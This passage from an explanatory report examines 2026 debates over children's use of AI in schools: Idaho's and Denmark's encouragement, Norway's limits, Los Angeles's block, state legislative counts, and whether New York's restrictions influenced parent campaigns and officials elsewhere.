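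Debbie Critchfield, the state superintendent, argued for the law with a story about a fourth-grade class. When she asked the children whether they used AI every day, all of them raised their hands. She concluded that the framework should "force adults to catch up with kids" (Lincoln, 2026). New York officials also argued in the spring that students already used AI, but later decided that fourth graders should not use it in class. The show of hands is weak evidence, since nine-year-olds may copy their classmates or count a voice assistant that plays songs. Even if all the children did use AI every day, the state would still have to show that using it at school as well would help them.

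Denmark published national recommendations in November 2025 to encourage generative AI in primary and lower secondary schools. Its education agency wants pupils to learn with AI and to think critically about it, according to Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025). Seven months later, neighboring Norway decided that children should master reading, writing and arithmetic first. Both approaches are reasonable, but the Stanford reviews found far too little research on young children to show which is right.

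The California Department of Education favors both learning about AI and learning with it, but Los Angeles students' own district blocks it. The Los Angeles County Office of Education, which supports local districts, also wants to spread AI training. Its *AI Implementation Plan* (2025) sets a goal that by June 2028, half of the county's school agencies will report that 80 percent of their students, staff and families have the guidance, training and resources to use AI responsibly. A district that blocks AI tools could still meet much of that goal with lessons about AI, but it could not give students practice with the tools.

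Many states have not chosen either side. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states by June. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 1 but allowed local choices, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*.

### Did New York's protest influence the others?

The campaigns mostly developed in parallel, though some of the campaigners worked together. Merod credits local groups of parents, teachers and other residents for the push in both New York and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles group began by campaigning about iPads, and administrators there attributed the AI pause to their own board's vote on screen time. The pause was already in place when they described it to the committee, so they almost certainly decided on it before Mamdani spoke that day. They could still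 have followed New York's debate in the spring, but none of the officials Blume and Dale quote mentioned it as a reason.

Norway's decision is even harder to trace to New York. Its government had banned smartphones from schools in 2024 and cited its own pupils' falling scores as the reason for the AI limits. It also acted more than two months before New York did. At that point, Samuels had promised stricter rules for young children but had not announced any.

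The best evidence of a connection is Fairplay's letter. Kelly Clancy was one of its five writers, and the AIM Coalition, Schools Beyond Screens and Illinois Families for Public Schools signed it. The main groups behind the campaigns in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago therefore shared a set of arguments by mid-April. The Chicago group's objection to voice recordings closely resembles Haimson's complaint about Amira, but both groups had worked on student privacy, so each could have arrived at it independently.

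The campaigners seem to have coordinated more closely by the fall. Pak reported protests in several other cities on November 11, the day of the AIM Coalition's rally at Google, and the shared date is unlikely to be a coincidence.

New York City may also have borrowed ideas from others. Carroll's bill drew the line at ninth grade ten months before the city did, which could help explain why the ban ran through eighth grade when Samuels had spoken mainly of three- to five-year-olds. The city's plan to turn off the AI in its 38 products or drop the software also matches Fairplay's model policy. But the city could have arrived at both on its own, since high school is a natural place to draw a line and turning off a feature is the obvious alternative to losing a whole program.
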